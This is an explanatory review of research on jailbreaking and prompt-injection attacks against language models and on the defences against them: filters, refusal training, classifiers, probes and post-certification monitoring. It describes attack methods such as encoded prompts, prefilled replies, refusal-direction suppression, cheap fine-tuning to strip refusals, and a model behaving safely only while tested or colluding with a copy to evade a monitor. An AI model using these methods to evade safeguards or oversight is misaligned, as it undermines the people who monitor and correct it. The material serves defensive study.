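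The 2026 version adds a small experiment with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard, an open filter from Meta, let through 34 per cent of them in plain form and between 66 and 88 per cent when the team encoded them. Google's ShieldGemma let through 79 per cent plain and 78 to 92 per cent encoded. These filters already missed many of the plain prompts, so the experiment is better evidence that small filters are weak than that cryptography defeats strong ones. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues later used the idea to get past the safeguards of several commercial chatbots with an ordinary user's access. Fairoze told Quanta Magazine, "We didn't really use any actual cryptography." Their attack relied on the filters being unable to decode what the model could, and a developer can narrow that gap with a stronger filter.

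A companion theorem covers output filters, including those that run for longer than the model. It proves that a model can exist whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, where harm is defined by a measure that takes far more computation to evaluate than the filter can perform. The theorem is relevant to outputs whose harm emerges only from their consequences, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. It has little bearing on instructions for a known weapon, which an expert can recognise by reading them.

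Some defences rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit for rewriting rules that leave safe prompts unchanged and are continuous, meaning that small changes in the prompt cause only small changes in the result. If prompts form a connected space, such a rule must also leave unchanged some prompt exactly on the threshold between safe and unsafe. Under further conditions on how steeply harm rises near that prompt, some unsafe prompts stay unsafe after rewriting. The proof is computer-checked. It does not cover classifiers that block prompts outright, because blocking is an abrupt change. For text made of separate units, the paper proves that a complete defence must send some different prompts to the same result, which an ordinary refusal does by design.

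### Behaviour that changes after testing

An adversary can also pass a safety test by waiting to attack until the test is over. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) calculates how much harm this allows. In the paper's model, an evaluator observes a system on a series of tasks and at some point certifies it. Nobody can revoke the certificate, whatever later results show. The adversary can tell when the system has been certified and still has access afterwards. It does nothing before certification, so until then the system behaves exactly like one that nobody is attacking.

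Let S₀ be the task at which an unattacked system receives its certificate, n the total number of tasks, and v the probability of a harmful event on each task once the adversary acts. The adversary can cause an expected

v × E[(n − S₀)₊]

harmful events after certification, where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The evaluator sees the same evidence with or without the adversary and so certifies at the same time. Every later task then carries the probability v.

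A longer test doesn't remove the problem. Suppose certification permits H further tasks without inspection, and an unattacked system has harmful events at a rate p and passes with probability at least 1 − γ. The adversary can then cause, on average, at least

H(v − p)(1 − γ)

additional harmful events. With 1,000 tasks, p at 0.1 per cent, v at 5 per cent and γ at 5 per cent, that is about 47. The length of the test doesn't appear in the formula. The 3/n rule for tests with no successes can be perfectly correct about the test period and still set no limit on what follows.

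Singh tested this on simulated banking agents. The experiment continued each of 48 certified histories with four more tasks under attack and four without an attack. The attacked runs produced 96 security violations in 192 tasks, and the runs without an attack produced none in 191. In a second experiment, a language model controlled the attack and received only unreliable hints about whether testing had ended. Its average estimate of the probability that testing had ended was 0.07 during the test and 0.74 afterwards. Violations rose from 1.41 per run with meaningless hints to 2.07 with informative ones, but the 95 per cent interval for the increase included zero when Singh scored undefined outcomes against the effect.

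The theorem no longer applies if someone keeps watching and can stop the system, and Singh proves a bound for that case. A monitor adds up evidence that harmful events are exceeding a reference rate and shuts the system down permanently when the evidence is strong enough. If a is the permitted probability of a false alarm, the number of events above the reference rate never exceeds

√(½H(log(H/a) + c)) + 1,

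where c depends only on the reference rate. With a at 5 per cent and a reference rate of 22.5 per cent, the limit is about 22 excess events in 100 tasks and 257 in 10,000. A hundred times as many tasks therefore allow only about twelve times as much excess harm, even if the adversary knows exactly how the monitor works.

In a live test against such an adversary, monitoring cut violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per run of 24 tasks. Part of the reduction came from stopping early, since the monitored agents completed only about 12 tasks on average, but violations per completed task also fell, from 0.50 to 0.31. The monitor needs a trustworthy record of harmful events. It acts only after some have occurred, so it offers little protection if a single event would be catastrophic.

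### Theorems that favour the defender

Several other 2026 papers prove guarantees for learned safeguards. One approach, smoothing, runs a model on many randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, delete random parts of the prompt and prove that the result cannot change if the attacker alters no more than a certain number of tokens.

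As a simplified example, suppose each copy keeps 20 randomly chosen tokens from a 100-token prompt, and the model refuses 90 per cent of the copies. If the attacker changes two tokens, about 64 per cent of copies contain neither of them, so at most 36 per cent of the votes can change. At least 54 per cent of the copies still lead to refusal, so the majority vote is still to refuse. If the attacker changes five tokens, about 68 per cent of copies contain at least one of them, so enough votes could change to overturn the majority, and refusal is no longer guaranteed.

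On Llama 3, the method reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent and kept 94.1 per cent of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a general analysis of how likely smoothing defences are to succeed.

These guarantees cover attackers who make limited changes to the text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examined the conditions behind several such defences. One guarantee holds only if the attacker adds a string that stops working when enough of its characters change, and another holds only if the added string is no longer than a set limit. An attacker who rewords the whole request meets neither condition, so the guarantees, though mathematically correct, do not apply.

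*MAGIC* (2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. It proves that if training reaches an equilibrium, every response the defender can give to any prompt is safe, which is stronger than an earlier result that responses are safe on average. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. "Safe" here means that the response earns a non-negative reward, so if a learned model supplies the reward, its errors carry over into the guarantee.

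A guarantee is easier to keep when it doesn't depend on judging what text means. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a learned defence against planted instructions with a rule that untrusted text can never authorise an action. The learned defence stopped 94 per cent of static attacks and 87 per cent of adaptive ones. The paper proves that the rule holds, and none of 12 adaptive attempts to authorise an action succeeded. Untrusted text could still mislead the model in ways that don't require authorisation.

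### From existence to cost

A proof that a jailbreak exists doesn't show how hard it is to find. Every password-protected account has some string that opens it, but the account can still be secure because an attacker would need too many guesses. Wolf and colleagues bound the length of a prompt, but even a five-sentence prompt is one of an astronomical number of possibilities, and their quick way of finding it needs a good stand-in for P₋. In the proof by Ball and colleagues, the attacker can create the disguised prompt with little computation, but only for a model that has the special decoding mode.

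*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures the expected number of dollars an attacker spends before finding a universal jailbreak. Its simulated attacker works through a fixed pool of techniques and pays both to find a candidate and to confirm that it works reliably. The estimate applies to that pool, so someone with a better technique could spend much less. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), a position paper, uses impossibility results to argue against general guarantees but accepts that narrower problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

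Some of these replies are weaker when the attacker is more capable. Such an attacker could build its own stand-in for P₋ from an open-weight model, although Wolf and colleagues did not test whether a stand-in made from one company's model works on another's. It could also divide a project into harmless parts more skilfully, but an attacker who understands a project well enough to do that usually needs less help. An attacker who has the plan but lacks the time or labour to produce the parts still benefits, because an AI model can produce them.

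Singh's result depends least on the attacker's skill at finding jailbreaks. The attacker has to recognise that testing is over and still have access, and a guarded model pursuing its own goal always has access to its own actions. The model would still have to behave exactly as a safe model would during the test, which a developer can make harder by hiding when tests happen. The developer can also keep monitoring after release, so that the theorem's conditions no longer hold.

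The cryptographic results also become much stronger if the model cooperates with the attacker. Ball and colleagues prove that if the two share a secret key, no filter running in polynomial time (the usual standard for feasible computation) can distinguish the attacker's disguised prompts from harmless ones, even if the filter has far more computing power than the model. A shared key is an unrealistic assumption for an outside user of a hosted chatbot. It is less unrealistic for two copies of one model that exchange messages monitored by a classifier, though they would still need a secret unknown to the classifier's operator, who can read their weights.

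## Experiments on trained refusals and trained resistance to planted instructions

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost anything, including a request for dangerous instructions. Developers change this with several kinds of further training, and many of the weaknesses attackers exploit come from how that training works.

### How developers train a refusal

Developers usually start with example answers. People, or another model, write conversations in which the assistant answers harmless requests and declines harmful ones. Training then makes each example answer more probable. For a request x and an example answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, it reduces the loss

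−Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The next stage uses comparisons. The model writes two answers, a and b, to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model r to these choices, so that the predicted probability of a rater preferring a is

1 / (1 + e^(r(x,b) − r(x,a))).

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model to raise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL.

The first term is the average reward for the model's own answers y. KL measures how far the model has moved from its earlier behaviour, and the constant β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is meant to keep the model from giving strange answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

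Human raters often disagree about how a model should refuse, and one may want a short apology while another wants a list of helplines. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, replaced part of the human judgement with written rules. A language model judges whether short statements about each answer are true, such as that it apologises or that it lectures the user, and a weighted sum of the results goes into the reward. When the safety policy changes, developers can edit the rules without collecting new ratings.

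Developers who add adversarial training also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because otherwise the model learns to refuse anything that contains an alarming word.

The newest of these methods trains a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. OpenAI described its version in *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024). A model receives a request and the relevant policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and developers keep the best ones. They delete the policy from the prompt and train on what remains, so the model learns to recall the policy on its own. They then use reinforcement learning, with a judge that can consult the policy. A model trained this way can work out that a request breaks a rule even if the request resembles none of the training examples.

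### Why training targets the average

All these methods measure success as an average over training data. If D is the collection of training requests and L(x) is the loss on request x, developers minimise

E over x in D of L(x).

An attacker looks for any x with a high loss, whether or not D contains anything like it. Suppose D holds a million requests and ten of them use an unusual style of wording. If all requests count equally, those ten carry one hundred-thousandth of the weight in the average loss, so reducing the loss on them barely lowers the average. A style that never appears in D has no effect on the average. The model may still refuse requests in that style, but only by generalising from other examples.

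A stricter form of adversarial training changes the target. It minimises

E over x in D of [ max over a in A of L(a(x)) ],

where A is a set of permitted alterations, and training searches for the worst alteration of each example as it goes. In image recognition, as Nasr and colleagues point out, only this form has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of alteration in A. For images, A can be every change that shifts each pixel by less than a set amount. Language has no equally natural set, because people can reword a request in endless ways, and searching through text at every training step is slow. Developers therefore often train on attacks collected beforehand, which brings them back to an average.

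### Two weaknesses found in 2024

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with versions that had received no safety training, and found that the training had mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer. Refusals tend to open with the same few phrases, and even a model without safety training will usually go on to refuse if its answer starts with one of them. Training could therefore achieve a low loss by changing little else.

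This left the models vulnerable to anyone who could write the start of the reply. An attacker who supplied the first five tokens raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 7B chat answered from zero to about 42 per cent. Training the model on answers that began harmfully and then broke off into a refusal reduced that share to about 3 per cent.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each layer of a model represents text as a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a fixed pattern in those numbers that can be strongly or weakly present. In each model, they found one direction that worked much like a switch for refusal. When they suppressed it, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Suppressing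 it barely affected the model's other abilities. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found several independent directions that control refusal, so the single-direction account was a simplification even for models of that generation.

Some of this has changed. Developers can train on answers that start to comply and then refuse, and a model that reasons before replying doesn't have to decide whether to refuse in its first few words. Output classifiers such as those in *Constitutional Classifiers* can also stop a harmful answer after it has started. The 2024 experiments used open-weight models, most of them far weaker than today's, so they don't show how deep refusal goes in a current hosted model. Customers of a hosted model also can't access its internal numbers, so the second weakness is mainly a problem for models whose weights are public.

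### Why refusals do not survive in open-weight models

Anyone who has a model's weights can keep training it, and training works the same way whether the developer or a stranger does it. Refusal training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to reverse a fairly small change in behaviour.

Removing trained refusals already cost little in 2023. Lermen and colleagues retrained Meta's Llama 2 70B chat on a single graphics processor for less than $200, and its refusal rate on two sets of harmful requests fell to about 1 per cent. Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo without access to its weights, using ten examples and OpenAI's retraining service for customers, for less than 20 cents. They also found that retraining on ordinary harmless data could weaken refusals by accident. A company that sells retraining can screen the data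 and test the resulting model, but nobody can do this when someone retrains a copy on a private computer.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards survive retraining. One approach simulates an attacker's retraining during the developer's own training and rewards weights that stay safe afterwards. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that two such defences could fail after small changes to the attacker's set-up. The defences covered only the kinds of retraining they had simulated.

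Removing the dangerous knowledge has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the data before training began. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and an attacker with more data and computing power could presumably teach them more. Filtering also doesn't help when the harmful skill is the same as a useful one, as it often is in programming. Refusal training is at most a small obstacle to a capable attacker who has the weights, though it still affects how the model responds to people who run it unmodified.

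### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

To resist prompt injection, a model has to learn whose instructions to follow. This is hard because the user's request and the untrusted document reach it as one sequence of tokens.

StruQ, a defence from 2024, uses reserved marker tokens to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. A conventional program deletes these markers from the untrusted text, so an outsider cannot forge them. Developers then train the model on documents that contain an extra instruction, with example answers that ignore it. Training for MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B from 2025, uses pairs of answers instead. One answer carries out the user's task and the other follows the planted instruction, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second.

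Circuit Breakers (2024) trains models to resist jailbreaks by acting on their internal activations instead of their words. Training pushes the activations for harmful text away from their values in the original model, while keeping those for harmless text close to their original values. A model that starts a harmful answer should then lapse into nonsense, however the answer began.

All three defences did well in their developers' tests. Nasr and colleagues attacked them and nine others in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025 that they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

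### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The team used four kinds of attacker, which differed in access and budget. Each repeatedly tried an input, scored the result and built on whatever scored best.

- The gradient attacker used the model's internal computation. The team considers this method unreliable on text and used it against only one defence.
- The reinforcement learning attacker was a language model with no safety training. It could read the method section of the paper that described the defence, and for each test case it had 32 sessions of five attempts, with its own weights updated along the way.
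- The search attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro to revise earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target per scenario. When it faced a filter, it also received the filter's confidence score.
- The human attackers were the participants in an online contest with more than 500 entrants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran, but didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

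The table gives attack success as a share of test cases, not of individual attempts. The static attacks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks, such as handling email and booking travel, while reading text that may contain planted instructions. Defences tested on other benchmarks have no figure in the static-attack column. For the four filters and MELON, the table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model.

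| Defence | How it works | Static attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% (search) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% (search) |
| RPO | Adds an automatically optimised safety instruction | – | 98% (reinforcement learning), 96% (gradient) |
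| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts internal states linked to harmful text | – | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | – | 100% (reinforcement learning) |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains on pairs of obedient and resistant answers | 2% | 96% (search) |
| Protect AI Detector | Filters text with a small classifier | 15% | 90% (search) |
| PromptGuard | Filters text with a small classifier | 26% | 94% (search) |
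| PIGuard | Filters text with a small classifier | 0% | 71% (search) |
| Model Armor | Filters text with Google's proprietary system | 28% | 90% (search) |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | – | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task (reinforcement learning) |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% (search) |

The last two defences rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel has a separate model try to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent takes the same action again, the untrusted text probably caused it. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search attacker succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without knowing about the defence and 95 per cent after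 learning how it worked, so secrecy helped somewhat but didn't stop most attacks.

Some of these successful attacks did little harm. In the StruQ test, for instance, the attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase. This shows that training hadn't reliably stopped the model from treating data as instructions, but not that the attacker could have made an agent carry out a complicated task.

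### What the defences changed

The most informative comparison is between MetaSecAlign and Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built from. With no other defence, training cut the success rate of static attacks from 35 to 5 per cent in the team's own runs. Search succeeded in 100 per cent of scenarios against the original model and 96 per cent against the trained one. In the scenarios where search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37. Search therefore needed two to three times as many queries, a smaller improvement in safety than the sevenfold drop in static attack success suggests. MetaSecAlign's training did not cover agents that call tools, so the test also measured how well its resistance carried over to that setting.

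The choice of main model affected the results more than most of the added defences did. When no defence was added, search attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in 75 per cent of scenarios, with a median of 58 queries, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 100 per cent, with a median of 13. Static attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a static test on that model could not have shown whether a defence helped.

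Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompts gave no more robustness than no defence. Their results for GPT-5 Mini support this less clearly. Spotlighting lowered the search attacker's success from 75 to 47 per cent, a large difference for a set of 80 scenarios, though Prompt Sandwiching lowered it only to 69. The search ran once per scenario, and its results vary a good deal between runs. The team expects that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so restarting the search would probably help the attacker more than extending it.

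PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it produced false positives and, on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74 to 39 per cent. PromptGuard left that share almost unchanged at 72 per cent but gave almost no protection against search. Many successful attacks looked like routine office messages, and a filter that checks a message out of context can't block those without also blocking real ones. The team still considers filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

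Combining defences did make attacks harder. With PIGuard added to MetaSecAlign, search succeeded in 64 per cent of scenarios and needed a median of 93 queries, compared with 100 per cent and 14 queries for plain Llama. But the agent completed only 38 per cent of its ordinary tasks, down from 57. Whether the added security justifies the lost performance depends on the work, but few customers would keep an agent that fails so often.

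### People against the search program

On the 29 scenarios that both contest participants and the search program attempted, the participants together succeeded in all of them, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours the participants, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and one success by anyone counted, whereas the program had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program.

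Success per submission was far lower. With Prompt Sandwiching, 0.2 or 0.3 per cent of submissions against GPT-5 Mini succeeded, depending on how much reasoning the model did. The rate without the defence was 0.2 per cent. A developer who looked only at the success rate per submission might think the model nearly secure, even though the crowd broke it.

In some challenges, submissions succeeded more often with a defence than without. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent with it. Entrants chose what to attack and how often, so a few skilled people, or one person resubmitting variants of a successful attack, could change the success rate a lot. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that PromptGuard made the model weaker.

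The study shows that a determined attacker with good feedback could break each of these defences, but it is a limited guide to anything else. The team generally tested each defence on its original benchmark, so figures of 98 and 90 per cent in the table do not show which of two defences is stronger. The attackers also had large budgets and could see the agent's reasoning or a filter's score, which an outsider who plants text on a web page rarely could. The team left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Those designs would have blocked most of the chosen attacks by construction, though they suit fewer tasks.

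The study also did not test the full safeguards of a leading hosted chatbot. Most of the 12 defences are research methods or small filters that a customer can add. The results are strong evidence against trusting a static test, and *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found the same gap between static and adaptive attacks on much newer models. The study's results are weaker evidence about how much protection a large company can achieve by training against adaptive attackers for several years.

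### Results for current models

Anthropic's system cards now report attacks that adapt to the model, and the results are much better than those of 2025, though they vary widely with what the agent is doing. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in well over half of the tests. Training had not taught it to recognise planted instructions equally well in every setting.

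Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, gives an adaptive attack success rate in coding of 0.41 per cent for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41 per cent is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, even a persistent attacker would nearly always fail within 200 attempts. If it is the share of single attempts that succeeded, and attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 56 per cent chance of succeeding within 200 attempts, compared with about 99 per cent for Opus 4.8.

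Anthropic described the new model as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 overall in resisting attacks on agents. It reported a clearer gain on a benchmark run by the outside firm Gray Swan, where attacks succeeded less often against Mythos 5 than against any other model so far. Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with looser restrictions on subjects such as biology and computer security, so Anthropic applies the results on planted instructions to both models.

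The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* found that resistance to planted instructions improved again with Fable 5.1 in September. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two versions of the latest model, 5.2, also share one underlying network. Any resistance that comes from training the main model should therefore be present in both, although their added classifiers differ.

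The companies' figures can't be used to rank them. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 per cent of planted instructions, so its failure rate was 2.87 per cent, about seven times Fable 5's 0.41 per cent. But the two companies used different tasks and attackers, and an attack that has had 200 chances to adapt is a harder test than a single fixed one.

A developer's adaptive test can also become less informative over time. If a company uses the same attack program on each new model and trains against what the program finds, the next model may get better at resisting that program than at resisting attackers in general. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their own automated attacks as a target. Outside testers with new methods offer a partial check if the developer hasn't already trained on their attacks.

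## Experiments on classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

A classifier only has to label text, so a developer can retrain it after a new attack without changing the model that customers use. Anthropic's researchers turned to classifiers partly because training the main model against known attacks hadn't carried over reliably to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code.

### From a written list to a trained network

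Mrinank Sharma and colleagues describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The constitution lists forbidden and allowed content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes high-school chemistry and the uses of common medicines. The team found the allowed list essential for keeping false positives down.

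A version of Claude without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The team then creates more examples by translating these, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A further model generates new attacks. The training data also includes harmless requests written by contractors.

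The input classifier is a language model that the team retrained to read a request and label it. The team also trained it on requests that set up a code with the model or otherwise ask for an answer nobody could understand without seeing the request. This training is a practical response to the coded answers that Glukhov and colleagues analysed.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. Training minimises

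λ × L_text + Σₖ L(y, p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)),

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and p is the estimate after the first k tokens. The second term penalises bad estimates at every point in the answer. The first, weighted by λ, keeps the network good at predicting ordinary text, which stabilises the training. Once the system has cut an answer off, it can't take the decision back, so only the highest estimate so far really matters. Training therefore begins with the separate estimates and gradually replaces each one with the running maximum.

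An output classifier can still stop an answer too late. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 answers (about 1.2 per cent) already contained harmful information when the classifier stopped them.

### Setting the threshold

Each classifier gives an exchange a score, and the system blocks exchanges that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. At a low threshold, the classifier catches 98 of the harmful exchanges and blocks 1 per cent of the rest, or about 10,000. At a higher threshold, it catches 90 and blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest, or about 1,000. The lower threshold therefore stops eight more harmful exchanges a day but blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or over 1,100 for each additional harmful exchange stopped. Even at the higher threshold, only about one in 12 blocked exchanges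 is harmful, because harmful exchanges are so rare.

These numbers are invented, but Anthropic made the same kind of choice with two thresholds at once. The team tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. The false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and by at most 5 percentage points on a benchmark of harmless requests that models are prone to refuse.

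Sharma and colleagues' prototype, which used a strict setting, would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's website. An improved system for the same subjects (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) reduced that to 1.74 per cent. A third system, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant.

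Only part of this improvement came from moving the thresholds. The team also expanded the list of allowed content and the training data, which can reduce both kinds of error. Larger classifiers and more training data consistently caught more jailbreaks at the same false positive rate.

The chemical-weapons classifiers cut the share of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 per cent, and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. Some of the attacks used techniques that the team had kept out of the training data, but the test was still static, meaning that the attacks did not adapt to the classifiers' responses.

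### What people could do against the first version

Anthropic invited 405 applicants to attack the prototype over about two months and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Of those invited, 183 took an active part, and the team's central estimate is that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. At a similar level of detail, the most successful participant got answers to six questions across all of their jailbreaks combined.

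The team found that a programming error caused one report's apparent complete success. The error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic doesn't count this against the classifiers, but an attacker would still have gotten the answers, so testing only the classifiers would have overstated the product's security.

The prototype's 44 per cent refusal rate also limits how far its results apply to a usable system. The public trial, from February 3 to 10, 2025, used eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post on *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. A second jailbreak was borderline universal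 because it needed changes for some questions and needed parts of the answer to the last one.

The 3,700 hours are the combined effort of all participants. The winning entry came from a team of two, who had at most a week. A developer estimating how much work a single skilled attacker needs would learn more from that team's hours than from the total, because much of the total came from people who never came close to succeeding.

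The trial made the attackers' work easier in two ways. First, an automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone planning real harm would have to find out by trying the instructions. This difference matters less for an attacker with enough expertise to judge the answers unaided. Second, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could have watched for people who repeatedly triggered them and retrained the classifiers.

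Partial answers may be much less useful than complete ones if a project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A user with a fully detailed answer completes a step 95 per cent of the time, and one with half the detail completes it 50 per cent of the time. An attacker who gets full answers for 30 steps and half answers for 20 is then

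(0.95 / 0.5)²⁰ ≈ 376,000

times less likely to finish than someone with an unguarded model. But the calculation gives the attacker one try at each step. Real people notice mistakes, ask again and look elsewhere for what is missing, as the researchers acknowledge, so the true reduction could be far smaller.

### Judging the whole exchange

The first version's output classifier received the answer without the request, so it could miss harmful answers that look harmless on their own. In further testing, Anthropic found jailbreaks that exploited this weakness. These jailbreaks also made the model less useful to the attacker, because a model reasons less well when it has to disguise its answers. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, one such jailbreak cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74 per cent to 32 per cent, and another cut it to 49 per cent. The large gap between the two results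 suggests that an attacker could find other jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report three successive classifier redesigns. The first replaces the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then keeps checking the answer in light of that request. This change made the safeguards use 50% more compute.

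The second redesign is a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and a larger one checks only the roughly 10 per cent that the small one flags. A flag from the small classifier doesn't block anything, so the developer can set its threshold low without annoying users.

The third redesign replaces the small classifier with a probe, which reads the main model's internal activations instead of its text. If ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, the probe computes

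p = σ(w · ψₜ + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns any number into a probability. The main model has already computed ψₜ in order to write its answer, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters.

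Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. One averages the score over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word can't trigger a block. The other gives most of the weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, so a probe trained equally on every token would learn to flag innocent openings.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of their two scores decides the outcome. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, in which a new system runs alongside the existing one so that its developers can measure it.

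In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
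| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold saving, compares the final system with the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. The saving over the original design is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, so cost is no longer much of an argument against screening everything.

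The drop in false positives is smaller than the 87 per cent Anthropic reports, which compares the final system's rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. The team's own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent of requests, and both intermediate systems refused fewer than the final one. The average over all traffic also hides differences between users. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so a chemist may meet far more refusals than one in 2,000.

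Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to develop. None got all eight questions answered at half the detail of an unguarded model. These counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the original and final designs were equally easy to break, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance of the final one accounting for at most one of their 14 serious jailbreaks. The evidence for judging the whole exchange is somewhat stronger. The three designs that do so had a combined 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the original. Chance alone would produce a gap that favourable less than 5 per cent of the time. Both calculations treat the campaigns as comparable, although Anthropic changed some of the questions and the rewards along the way.

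The cascade's record is a reason to be cautious about the final system. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak that made the cascade give answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The programme's result was accurate for its participants and the rewards they were offered, and the same limit applies to the 1,736 hours.

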